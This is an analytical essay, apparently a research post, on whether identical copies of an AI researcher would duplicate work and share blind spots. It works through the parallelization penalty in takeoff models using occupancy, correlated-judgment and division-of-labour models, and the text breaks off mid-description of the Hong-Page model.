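# Do identical AI researchers get in each other's way? Homogeneity and the parallelization penalty in takeoff models

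## How takeoff models count copies of an AI researcher

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software, which produces better or more numerous AI researchers, who improve the software again, faster each time, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human research ability to far beyond it "takeoff", and several have built mathematical models of how long it might take. Most of the methods in these models come from the economics of growth. The models treat progress in AI software as growth in a population of researchers, then estimate how much faster a larger population would work.

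The members of that population are copies of a trained AI model. The model's weights, a large file of numbers, determine how it turns what it reads into what it writes. A company can load this file onto many machines at once, and each running instance is a copy. Copies may have different instructions, and their memories fill with different material as they work, but their weights are identical. A laboratory needs only the compute (processing power) to run another copy, but to add a second first-rate human chemist it has to find one, who will have studied under different people, read different papers and formed different prejudices.

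Modellers agree that a thousand researchers do less than a thousand times the work of one. They therefore discount the number of researchers using an exponent, λ (lambda), called the parallelization penalty. They took its value from human researchers and applied it to copies of a single AI.

### From better software to more researchers

"Software" here covers everything in AI progress apart from the chips: network architectures, training methods, data, and scaffolding (ordinary programs that let models use tools or work in teams). *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from AI that can do every part of AI research. It argues that soon after such a system exists, its developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

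The simplest way for better software to increase the number of copies is to reduce the compute each one needs. If an improvement halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Forethought estimated, from evidence it considers rough, that this efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, a fixed set of chips could run four times as many copies after a year.

But better software also makes each AI more capable and faster, which is harder to count. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), convert those gains into copies as well. By their definition, software has doubled when research speeds up by as much as it would if twice as many copies were running. If a developer finds a way to train twice as efficiently and uses it to train a more capable model, toy machine-learning experiments suggest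 that the improvement is worth about 1.7 doublings of the population, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2. Some of the growth in the "population" in these models therefore represents better researchers rather than more of them. By this definition, the less extra copies speed up research, the more copies a given gain in ability is worth.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a million-fold rise in effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and considerably more capable. Forethought uses this estimate to illustrate six years' worth of progress. On that estimate, a developer that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, would end with 30 million, thinking at 120 times human speed.

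The starting headcount is no longer far-fetched. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the post reported that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, with a human supervising, and as fully autonomous in no area that it measured, so these agents are not equivalent to 30,000 top experts.

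### The law of motion

Davidson and Houlden's model comes down to three equations:

$$\dot{S} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

$$R = (bL)^{\alpha}(cC)^{1-\alpha}$$

$$L = dS$$

$S$ is the level of software and $\dot{S}$ is how fast it rises. $R$ is research input, which combines cognitive labour $L$ with compute for experiments $C$ (the chips researchers use to test their ideas). The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on cognitive labour, and 1−α is the weight on experiments. The exponent β, above 0, reflects how improvements get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. λ is the parallelization penalty. At λ = 1, doubling research input doubles the pace of progress, and the lower λ is, the less that doubling raises the pace. The constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ set the starting speed.

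The third equation makes labour proportional to software once AI does all the research, so better software increases labour, which improves software further. Experiment compute is assumed to stay fixed. The second equation combines the two inputs in a way that lets additional labour keep compensating for scarce experiments, though at a diminishing rate. A modeller who thought that experiments set a hard limit on progress would choose a different formula.

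Forethought's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. When software doubles, the population of researchers doubles with it, which multiplies the pace of progress by $2^{\lambda\alpha} = 2^{0.3}$, or 1.23. The next improvements are also harder to find, which multiplies the pace by $2^{-\beta} = 2^{-0.25}$, or 0.84. Together these give 1.035, so each doubling of software arrives about 3.5 per cent faster than the one before.

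What decides the matter is whether λα is larger or smaller than β, and modellers express this as a ratio, the returns to software R&D:

$$r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

With the median values, r is 1.2. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, however fast it was at the start. Forethought also models a ceiling on how good software can get by having r fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the ceiling. A run that starts with r at 1.2 therefore drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and the ceiling.

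The ratio is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so one can try to estimate it from the history of human research by dividing the growth of the output by the growth of the workforce. Davidson and Houlden start from work by the research group Epoch on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They double this figure to 2.8 to count gains in capability, and raise it to about 4 to count improvements made after a model's main training run. They then lower it to 3 to account for fixed experiment compute, to 1.7 for a fixed scale of hardware, and to 1.2 for the tendency of returns to worsen over time.

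None of those adjustments accounts for replacing a varied population of people with copies of one model. The starting figure of 1.4 includes the human λ, and the adjustments leave that λ unchanged. The 1.4 is also uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports estimates for three domains of AI that fall on both sides of 1, based on very imperfect measures of research inputs and outputs.

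### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

The parallelization penalty applies to the number of copies but not to how fast each copy thinks, which modellers call serial speed. A copy that thinks twice as fast does two days' work in one, in the same order, without needing to consult other copies or getting in their way.

For a definite case, Forethought supposes that each human researcher at an AI company gives way to 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much thinking as before. With λ = 0.6, thirty times as many researchers count as $30^{0.6}$, or about 7.7 times as many. Thinking is only half of what research needs (α = 0.5), so the effect on the pace of progress is the square root of that:

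$$30^{\lambda\alpha} = 30^{0.3} \approx 2.8$$

Thirty times the thinking speed escapes λ and meets only α:

$$30^{\alpha} = 30^{0.5} \approx 5.5$$

Multiplied together, the two make software progress about 15 times as fast.

The same factor of 30 speeds up progress twice as much when it comes as faster thinking rather than extra copies. The full factor of 900 would make progress a little under 8 times as fast if it came entirely as extra copies at human speed, and 30 times as fast if it came entirely as speed. A forecast therefore depends on how a developer's AI is divided between number of copies and speed, and any extra penalty for sameness would apply to the number of copies.

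The worked example uses a slightly different equation from the law of motion. The law of motion applies λ to all research input, including speed and experiments, and putting the 900-fold increase through it would again give a little under 8. The worked example applies λ only to the number of researchers working in parallel. This second version seems right for an initial jump in which speed and numbers both rise. The choice makes little difference for what follows, because by then the model has converted every improvement into an equivalent number of copies.

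Davidson and Houlden compared the estimate of 15 with surveys of AI researchers and other methods, most of which gave speed-ups between 10 and 28 times. They deliberately chose a lower final forecast, with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32.

### Where λ comes from

The exponent λ comes from a model of economic growth in Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy would grow faster if it put more people into research, but the records of industrialised countries did not bear that out. Jones's modified model made long-run growth depend on how fast the population grows. In it, the flow of new ideas is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, multiplied by a power of the existing stock of ideas. Davidson and Houlden's first equation is the same, except that software replaces ideas and research input includes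 experiments.

Jones and Williams (1995), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, use the term "stepping on toes effect" for the congestion that λ measures. Their example is a patent race, in which several firms run parallel programmes, each hoping to finish first. When research effort increases, more of it duplicates others' work, so the average researcher contributes less.

In that example, researchers duplicate work done at other companies. According to textbook accounts of Jones's model, a single firm avoids this problem because the people in one research department know what their colleagues are working on, though this may not hold in large organisations. In a takeoff model, all the copies work for one developer, which has no reason to race against itself. The original argument for a λ below 1 therefore does not directly apply, and the number needs another justification.

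For human researchers, λ combines several causes of the parallelization penalty. The most obvious is duplication, as when two teams spend a year on the same idea and one team's work adds nothing. Communication also takes more time as numbers grow. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950, so each person spends a growing share of the week finding out what the others are doing. Some steps must also happen in order, because nobody can interpret an experiment before it has run, or design the next one before somebody has interpreted the first. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, adding researchers can't make the whole project more than ten times faster. Forethought's example is that nine women can't make a baby in a month. The last cause is talent dilution. A field that doubles in size has usually hired its best people already, so the newcomers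 are less able on average, which would not happen with copies of one model.

Only the duplication of projects depends directly on how alike the researchers are. People with the same training who read the same papers tend to reach for the same next idea, and copies are about as alike in training as possible. Communication depends mostly on the number of researchers, and likeness may even help, since colleagues with a common background need fewer explanations. The length of a training run doesn't depend on how alike the researchers are. Talent dilution concerns differences in ability rather than outlook.

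We therefore can't infer from a human λ of, say, 0.6 how a population of copies would fare. Replacing people with copies would remove one component of λ, might shrink another, would leave the ordering of steps roughly unchanged and could make duplication much worse. The net effect could go either way, depending on how large each component was to begin with, and neither Forethought nor the builders of the other main takeoff model have divided their λ into parts.

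### The values in use

The other model is the AI Futures Model, by the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it and contrasts it with Davidson and Houlden's. The model centres on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. It applies the parallelization penalty only to coding labour. It adds up all the human and AI coding labour, raises the total to a power of about 0.5, and combines the result with experiment compute to get the rate at which the company can run experiments. It then multiplies that rate by research taste, which carries no such penalty. Copies can therefore get in each other's way when they write code, but the model has no term for thousands of them sharing the same taste and choosing the same experiments.

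The 0.5 is one of the model's parameter values. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that only some of these values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

An informal exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many of these forecasters argue, shows the reasoning behind such guesses more clearly. One participant had lowered his median for λ to 0.4, but said that very little evidence pinned it down and that there might be some for values as low as 0.2. Another found values this low hard to believe. At λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers of average skill at OpenAI would be worth one such researcher thinking 16 times as fast ($1000^{0.4} \approx 16$), and at 0.2 they would be worth one thinking 4 times as fast. Yet 0.4 looked reasonable over a shorter range, where it implies that a thousand researchers equal a hundred working 2.5 times as fast. The objector ended up at about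 0.55 for the changes in headcount that are likely to matter. The two then began to suspect that they had been discussing different quantities, and that one of them had included the shortage of experiment compute in λ. His λ would then be closer to what Forethought writes as λα, for which its median is 0.3.

The objection also applies outside that exchange. A single exponent implies that going from one researcher to ten brings the same proportional gain as going from a hundred thousand to a million. Nobody has much reason to believe this, and takeoff models apply the exponent to populations far larger than any human field it could have been estimated from.

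The last column of the table is a simple calculation of how many researchers thirty would count as, before accounting for experiment compute.

| Model or estimate | λ | What the penalty applies to | How its users chose it | Thirty researchers count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 0.6 | All research input in the law of motion; only the number of researchers in the worked example | A median assumption; the simulations vary λα between 0.15 and 0.6 | 7.7 |
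| AI Futures Model | about 0.5 | Coding labour only | A default setting, which users can change | 5.5 |
| Informal estimates on LessWrong | 0.4 to 0.55 | Researchers at an AI company | Intuition about trading numbers for speed | 3.9 to 6.5 |

The values are similar, but this is weak evidence that they are right, since the people who chose them read and comment on each other's work. Nobody measured any of them on AI copies. The AI Futures Model uses the same penalty for AI and human labour. One of its builders agreed that it would ideally have different ones, in reply to a reader who thought AIs might coordinate better than people.

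Data from inside an AI company are beginning to appear, but they don't yet provide an estimate of λ. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives its main finding, that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with most of the acceleration probably due to AI doing AI research. λ can't be calculated from that doubling and the 30,000 agents, because the agents are not interchangeable with human researchers and people still direct most of what they do. METR also reported no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, which bears more directly on λ,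 but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks before publication, so outsiders cannot check it.

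## Why identical copies repeat work and share blind spots

Of the causes that λ combines in human research, duplicated effort depends most directly on how similar the researchers are. Two small mathematical models illustrate the effects of this similarity. In the search model, copies look for research directions that no other copy has tried. In the judgment model, they pool their opinions on a question, such as whether an experiment is worth the compute. Nobody has fitted either model to an AI company, and both leave out communication, experiments and the order in which research steps must happen.

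### Searching for new directions

Suppose that each copy independently picks one research direction from a long list. The copies have the same weights, so they pick from the same probability distribution, and direction $i$ has probability $p_i$ for every copy. Suppose also that a direction pays off the first time a copy works on it and that repeats are worthless. The chance that one copy passes over direction $i$ is $1-p_i$, so the chance that all $n$ copies pass over it is $(1-p_i)^n$. Adding up the chances that at least one copy picks each direction gives the expected number of different directions covered:

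$$D(n) = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Probability theorists call this an occupancy problem and usually describe it as throwing balls into boxes. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys the known results.

If 100 copies each independently pick one of 100 directions at random, there is a 37 per cent chance ($0.99^{100}$) that they all miss any given direction, so they cover about 63 directions on average. A manager who gave each copy a different direction would cover all 100.

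Copies repeat more work when they favour some directions over others, as most researchers do. Suppose the $i$-th most popular direction has a probability $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-s}$, with $s$ above 1. At $s = 2$, the second most popular direction attracts a quarter as many copies as the most popular one, and the tenth attracts a hundredth as many. At least one of the $n$ copies will probably try a direction if the expected number picking it, $n p_i$, is about one or more. Ignoring a constant, this holds down to the rank at which $n\,i^{-s} = 1$, which is $i = n^{1/s}$, so the number of different directions tried grows roughly as $n^{1/s}$.

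*A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law* (Boytsov, 2017) proves this for the words of a text. Under Zipf's law, a few words are very common and most are rare. If a writer drew words independently from such a distribution, the number of different words would grow as the text's length to the power $1/s$, which is Heaps' law. Gnedin and colleagues give the general result for boxes, extending Samuel Karlin's 1967 work.

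If every new direction adds equally to progress, the pace of research is proportional to the number of directions covered, and

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{s}$$

Forethought's λ of 0.6 then corresponds to an $s$ of about 1.67, and a λ of 0.4, the lowest of the informal estimates, to an $s$ of 2.5. At 1.67, 47 per cent of copies pick the most popular direction, and at 2.5 three quarters do. An AI model whose choices are more concentrated therefore has a lower λ. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found some concentration when it sampled combinations of three research topics from AI models. Claude included the same topic in 43 per cent of its combinations.

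The table gives the expected number of different directions for four distributions.

| Copies | 100 equally likely directions | Power law, s = 1.67 | Power law, s = 2.5 | Each direction half as likely as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 63 | 22 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 89 | 20 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 354 | 52 | 14 |

Only the power laws behave roughly as takeoff models assume, with every tenfold increase in copies multiplying the result by about the same factor (4 for the first power law, 2.5 for the second). When all directions are equally likely, λ is close to 1 for the first few copies and falls to zero once they have exhausted the list. In the last column, each doubling of the copies eventually adds only one new direction, so λ keeps falling towards zero. Assuming a constant λ therefore means making an assumption about directions so unlikely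 that nobody has seen a copy choose them.

An $s$ of 1.67 is not a reliable measurement of how researchers choose ideas, for two reasons. First, duplication is only one of the effects behind a human λ of 0.6, so the $s$ for duplication alone would be lower. Second, different processes can produce the same power law. *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems* (2026) compares random sampling from a fixed distribution with step-by-step innovation as explanations of Heaps' law. If an AI company's new ideas grew as the 0.6 power of its headcount, that alone would not show that its copies were drawing ideas from a power-law distribution.

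The assumption that repeats are worthless is also harsh, because one copy can succeed where another failed. Suppose each attempt at a direction succeeds with probability $q$. The chance that a copy picks direction $i$ and succeeds is $q p_i$, which follows the same power law as before, so the exponent λ is still $1/s$. With $q$ at one quarter, a thousand copies succeed at about as many directions as 250 copies that never failed.

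The same expression applies when a language model attempts one problem many times and a single right answer counts as success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, so the chance of total failure on any one problem should shrink exponentially. But experiments found that average success over a set of problems improved much more slowly, with its negative logarithm falling as a power of $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this happens when the distribution of success rates has a power-law tail near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts is $1/(k+1)$, or about 9 per cent after ten attempts and 1 per cent after a hundred.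 The easy problems are soon solved, and further progress depends on how many very hard ones there are. Results at large $n$ in the search model likewise depend on the items with tiny probabilities.

### What being identical adds

So far, the researchers could have been people with the same tastes rather than copies. To see the effect of replacing a varied population with copies, suppose there are 100 researchers from two schools of thought. Fifty each pick a direction at random from directions 1 to 50, and the other fifty each pick one at random from directions 51 to 100. Together they cover 63.6 directions on average. A hundred copies of a generalist AI model, each picking at random from all 100 directions, cover almost as many, 63.4. But a hundred copies of a model that learned only the first school's approach cover 43 on average, and adding more copies could never raise the total above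 50.

If a mixed population and a population of identical copies have the same average probability distribution over research directions, the mixed one always covers at least as many directions. The gap is small as long as no individual gives much probability to any one direction, so being identical matters little by itself. But copies cover far fewer directions if the distribution they share is narrower than the average of the people they replace.

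Even identical searchers who cannot communicate may do well if they randomise in the right way. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, studied $k$ searchers who all run the same program and differ only in their random draws. They are looking for a treasure in an endless row of boxes, where finding it quickly matters most if it lies near the start. If every searcher opened the boxes in order, $k$ of them would be no faster than one, and if they divided up the boxes they would be $k$ times as fast. In the best strategy without communication, each searcher opens two boxes at random from the first $k+1$, then two more from the first $2(k+1)$, and so on, never reopening a box. This makes the search faster than a lone searcher by a factor of

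$$\frac{k}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)^2$$

For 30 searchers the speedup is 8, close to the 7.7 that a λ of 0.6 would give. For a thousand it is about 250, where a λ of 0.6 would give 63. The lack of coordination slows these searchers by a factor of about four, however many there are. In a takeoff model, that would change the starting speed but leave λ at 1, because the searchers widen their range in proportion to their number. A copy with fixed habits does not widen its range, and draws from the same distribution regardless of how many colleagues it has.

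### Pooling judgments

Researchers also have to settle questions that they can't quickly test, such as which of two proposals deserves the next large training run. An obvious use for spare copies is to ask many of them and average the answers. Suppose that $n$ equally accurate copies each make an estimate, that each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). One can picture each error as the sum of a part that all the copies share, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a private part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging makes the private parts cancel out but leaves the shared part as it was:

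$$\text{variance of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

The average of $m$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the related point that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones.

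For a positive $\rho$, the effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, ten copies count as 3.6 independent judges, a hundred count as 4.8, and a thousand count as just under 5. The typical error of their average never falls below about 45 per cent ($\sqrt{0.2}$) of a single copy's error, however many copies the developer runs. The correlation between identical copies may be higher than 0.2. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, even though the judges came from five different models with two prompts each.

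No single λ can describe such a ceiling. At $\rho = 0.2$, a 1 per cent increase in the number of copies raises the effective number of judges by 0.29 per cent when there are ten copies and by 0.004 per cent when there are a thousand, so the λ for judgment would be 0.29 in the small team and almost zero in the large one.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. Suppose each copy answers yes-or-no questions, and is right 90 per cent of the time on four fifths of them and 30 per cent of the time on the rest. A single copy is then right 78 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote of a thousand copies is right on almost all the easier questions and wrong on almost all the harder ones, so it scores 80 per cent. The other 999 copies add only two percentage points overall, and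 on the harder questions they reduce the chance of a right answer from 30 per cent to almost zero.

If somebody can check the answers, only one copy needs to be right, and the other answers can be discarded. With the same copies, hard questions and correlation, the chance that at least one of ten copies is right is 97 per cent. An average includes every copy's error, so the formula for the effective number of judges applies to pooling answers but not to searching for a correct one.

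Research involves both searching and choosing, and how much of each depends on how easily researchers can recognise a good result. A copy that has written a faster version of a program can time it, so a thousand copies trying a thousand versions are searching. If the thousand proposals are for how to use the laboratory's one large training run, nobody can test them all, and somebody has to choose. If the copies choose by vote, the ceiling applies at that step, and the group may well have produced the best proposal and then voted it down. Much of what the AI Futures Model calls research taste is this kind of choosing, so the model's parallelization penalty does not apply to it.

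### How copies of one model come to differ

Copies with identical weights write different things because of random sampling and differences in their instructions and working memory. If they all wrote the same thing, they would be useless as a team.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities from the text so far, including that token. Two copies given the same input may therefore draw different words early on, and because each continues from its own text, a small difference in the first sentence can lead to a different research plan. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so copies with the same input write nearly the same text. Raising the temperature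 makes unlikely tokens more common, including those that lead to mistakes. At a fixed temperature, each copy samples separately from the same distribution, as the search model assumes.

Giving copies different instructions changes the distribution of ideas they draw from. A developer might tell one copy to look for ways to save memory and another to question the training data, which would make them resemble researchers from different schools of thought.

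Working memory has a similar effect but builds up over time. After a week's work, each copy has read its own set of files and seen the results of its own experiments. Those results come from outside the model, so they can lead a copy to ideas it would never have had unprompted. But if every copy starts the day by reading the same summary of progress, their distributions move closer together again.

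Making copies work on different things is probably easier than making them judge differently. Instructions and memory change what a copy looks at, but every copy interprets what it sees with the same weights. If a model tends to dismiss a certain kind of anomaly as noise, copies working on memory use and on training data may both dismiss it. When Kohli reworded the prompts and changed the temperature, nine AI judges still counted as only two to two and a half independent ones.

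### Duplicated effort and shared blind spots

Copies can miss a direction for two reasons. Sometimes they could have chosen it, but too many of them chose something else. Assigning copies to different directions can fix this duplicated effort. In other cases, the direction is a shared blind spot, meaning that every copy has zero probability of choosing it. Its term in the search model is $1-(1-0)^n$, which is zero however large $n$ is. Gnedin and colleagues rule out blind spots by assuming that every box has a probability above zero, so that some ball eventually lands in each one.

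The AI model that learned only one school's approach both repeated work and had blind spots. Its hundred copies covered 43 of the 50 directions it can think of. A manager with a list of those 50 could get them all covered, but better management could not raise the total further. Someone who knew of a 51st direction could send a copy to explore it, but another copy could not add it to the list, because it would think of only the same 50. In the judgment model, the shared part of the error corresponds to a blind spot. Giving each copy a different question to judge saves labour, but the same bias affects every answer.

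A probability of exactly zero is rare in practice, because a language model assigns some probability to almost any text unless the sampling program cuts off the unlikely tokens. But the probabilities of successive steps multiply, so an argument that needs twenty unusual steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a probability of $10^{-20}$. A takeoff forecast can treat that as zero, because thirty million copies making one attempt every second for a year would make about $10^{15}$ attempts and almost certainly miss the argument.

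Adding copies can uncover directions that are merely rare. If each copy draws once and has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a particular direction, 30,000 copies have a 3 per cent chance of finding it and 30 million are practically certain to. The population growth in Forethought's example would therefore uncover many directions that had seemed out of reach, but it would not remove true blind spots.

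It is hard to tell by experiment whether copies will never find an idea or will find it only very rarely. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a given number of samples cannot resolve success rates below one divided by that number. Ten thousand failures in a row are about as likely with a success rate of one in a million as with a rate of zero. A developer whose copies had missed an idea ten thousand times would not know whether to run a million more of them or train a different model.

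## The case that sameness slows takeoff seriously

The case for a serious slowdown usually starts with the concern that identical AI researchers will have the same ideas. An essay by Ryan Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland imagines an automated AI company with 50 times as many workers, each more capable and thinking 50 times as fast. An online commenter objected that 1,000 AI research groups running in parallel might arrive at "the same 20 insights 50 times", and that the difficulty of managing the groups and combining their results might grow faster than the number of groups.

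If a thousand groups have one insight each, but only 20 of those insights are different, λ is about 0.43 ($1000^{0.43} \approx 20$). The commenter's number is an illustration with no data behind it, and the λ it implies is near the pessimistic end of the range that forecasters already use. If those 20 were all the insights the AI could ever have, the parallelization penalty would be much worse, because further groups would add nothing.

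The commenter concluded only that a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one. Another participant replied that even at a λ of 0.4, about the harshest penalty they had heard of, 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, and the imagined workers were also 50 times as fast. Anyone who expects a serious slowdown has to argue that additional copies contribute far less than this.

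### A hundred Einsteins

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why duplicated research is worth so little. He is head of economics at Epoch, the group whose computer-vision estimates Davidson and Houlden used. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as many of the same goods, and customers can use them all. A second research team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's description. Doubling the inputs to research therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum return.

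Trammell then supposes that all instances of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 are as clever as Einstein. Their biases would still be highly correlated, he writes, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein helped found quantum theory but never accepted that its later form was complete, and Niels Bohr spent years answering his objections. A hundred copies of Einstein would presumably have shared his doubts.

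This goes well beyond the remark about 20 insights, since it makes 99 extra geniuses worth less than one different colleague. The judgment model gives the condition under which that would be true. If Einstein and Bohr made independent errors, they would count as two judges, and a hundred copies count as fewer than two when

$$\frac{100}{1+99\rho} < 2$$

which requires a correlation ρ above about 0.5. Two physicists of the same era were not independent, though. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the copies' errors would need a correlation above about 0.6. For finding new ideas, the comparison depends on whether Bohr was likely to think of things that Einstein would almost never have thought of. Nobody can rerun the history, and quantum mechanics had many other contributors, so the example makes the worry vivid without giving much evidence for it.

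Trammell calls the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation, but he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones by training instances differently. His own growth model concerns limits on coordinating research, which would apply even if the researchers were all different.

### Everybody chooses the best method

Sameness can slow research even when the copies make no mistakes. The philosopher Kitcher (1990) argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a scientific community can do badly because all its members reason well. He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out structures, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. Everybody agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses X-rays, and the problem remains unsolved.

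Suppose that X-rays would succeed with probability $p_1$ if the chemists put unlimited effort into them, and model-building with probability $p_2$. The number $k$ measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. Kitcher simplifies the algebra by assuming that at most one of the methods can work, so the two chances add up. If $n$ of the $N$ chemists use X-rays, the chance that somebody finds the structure is

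$$p_1\left(1-e^{-kn}\right) + p_2\left(1-e^{-k(N-n)}\right)$$

and the best number to put on X-rays is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

Suppose there are ten chemists, with $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and $k = 0.5$. If all ten use X-rays, their chance of success is 50 per cent. The formula gives $n = 5.5$, and the best whole-number split is six on X-rays and four on models, which raises the chance to 73 per cent. The tenth chemist on X-rays adds only 0.2 percentage points, while the first to build models would add 12.

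The loss from conformity grows with the workforce. If all the chemists use X-rays, raising their number from ten to a hundred improves their chance of success by less than half a percentage point, because X-rays alone can never give them more than a 50 per cent chance. A hundred chemists who divide themselves sensibly between methods have almost an 80 per cent chance. In a takeoff model where the number of copies keeps doubling, adding copies to the favoured method would soon be nearly worthless.

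In human science, disagreement prevents some of this conformity. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists appeared to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks that geology was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable. Copies given the same evidence tend to apply the same standards and rank the theories in the same order, so a laboratory staffed by copies has no dissenter like du Toit unless somebody deliberately creates one.

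Ambition also spreads human researchers across methods. Kitcher imagines a second community, where each chemist cares only about winning a prize and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. This gives chemists a reason to leave a crowded method. The first to leave X-rays would raise his chance of the prize from 5 per cent to 12 per cent. The ten would settle at seven on X-rays and three on models, which is nearly as good as the best split. By default, copies working for one developer have no such rivalry to spread them out.

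The obvious reply is that a single laboratory can assign its researchers to projects. Kitcher introduces the problem by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" who controls the whole scientific workforce, and argues that heads of laboratories can help by moving many people to a neglected method at once. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that institutions can also bring about a good distribution of effort, so it need not depend only on the unplanned result of individual choices. An AI developer has more control than any human institution, since it can write each copy's instructions.

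But the philosopher-monarch also judges the merits of theories without error, which a developer can't do. To see how much this matters, suppose a planner believes model-building has a 2 per cent chance of working with unlimited effort, when the true figure is 30 per cent. The planner would still assign two of the ten chemists to it, because the last few people on X-rays add so little.

| How the ten chemists divide | X-rays | Models | Chance of success |
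|---|---|---|---|
| All rank the methods alike and choose the better one | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| A planner who knows the true odds assigns them | 6 | 4 | 73% |
| Each competes for a prize | 7 | 3 | 72% |
| A planner who badly underrates model-building assigns them | 8 | 2 | 68% |

This planner loses five percentage points if it misjudges the odds by a factor of 15. It would leave out model-building altogether only if it put the chance of success below about 0.5%, or had never thought of the approach. So central planning largely solves the conformity problem, at least in this example, but a planner that was another copy would still miss the blind spots it shared with the rest. A human manager might notice them, though this would get harder as the copies' work sped up.

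Putting everyone on one method is sometimes better than dividing the work. In another version of the model, Kitcher supposes that a method achieves little until a critical mass of people work on it. If the better method can absorb the entire workforce before its returns run out, everyone should work on it. An AI laboratory may face this choice when two designs each need most of its chips for a training run. Half the chips would be too few for either design, so copies that all prefer the better one lose nothing by agreeing.

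### Ten copies on a ring

While Kitcher's chemists choose between methods, Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model researchers using their methods. In their model, a group of identical researchers does no better than one of them alone. They place 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Agents, which are simple search programs, move around the ring looking for high values. Each agent has a fixed, ordered list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12, so there are 1,320 possible agents.

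An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) first checks the point one step clockwise from where it is and moves there if that point has a higher value. It then does the same for the point four steps ahead, then eleven steps ahead, and repeats the list until none of the three steps leads to an improvement. Its score is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 possible starting points.

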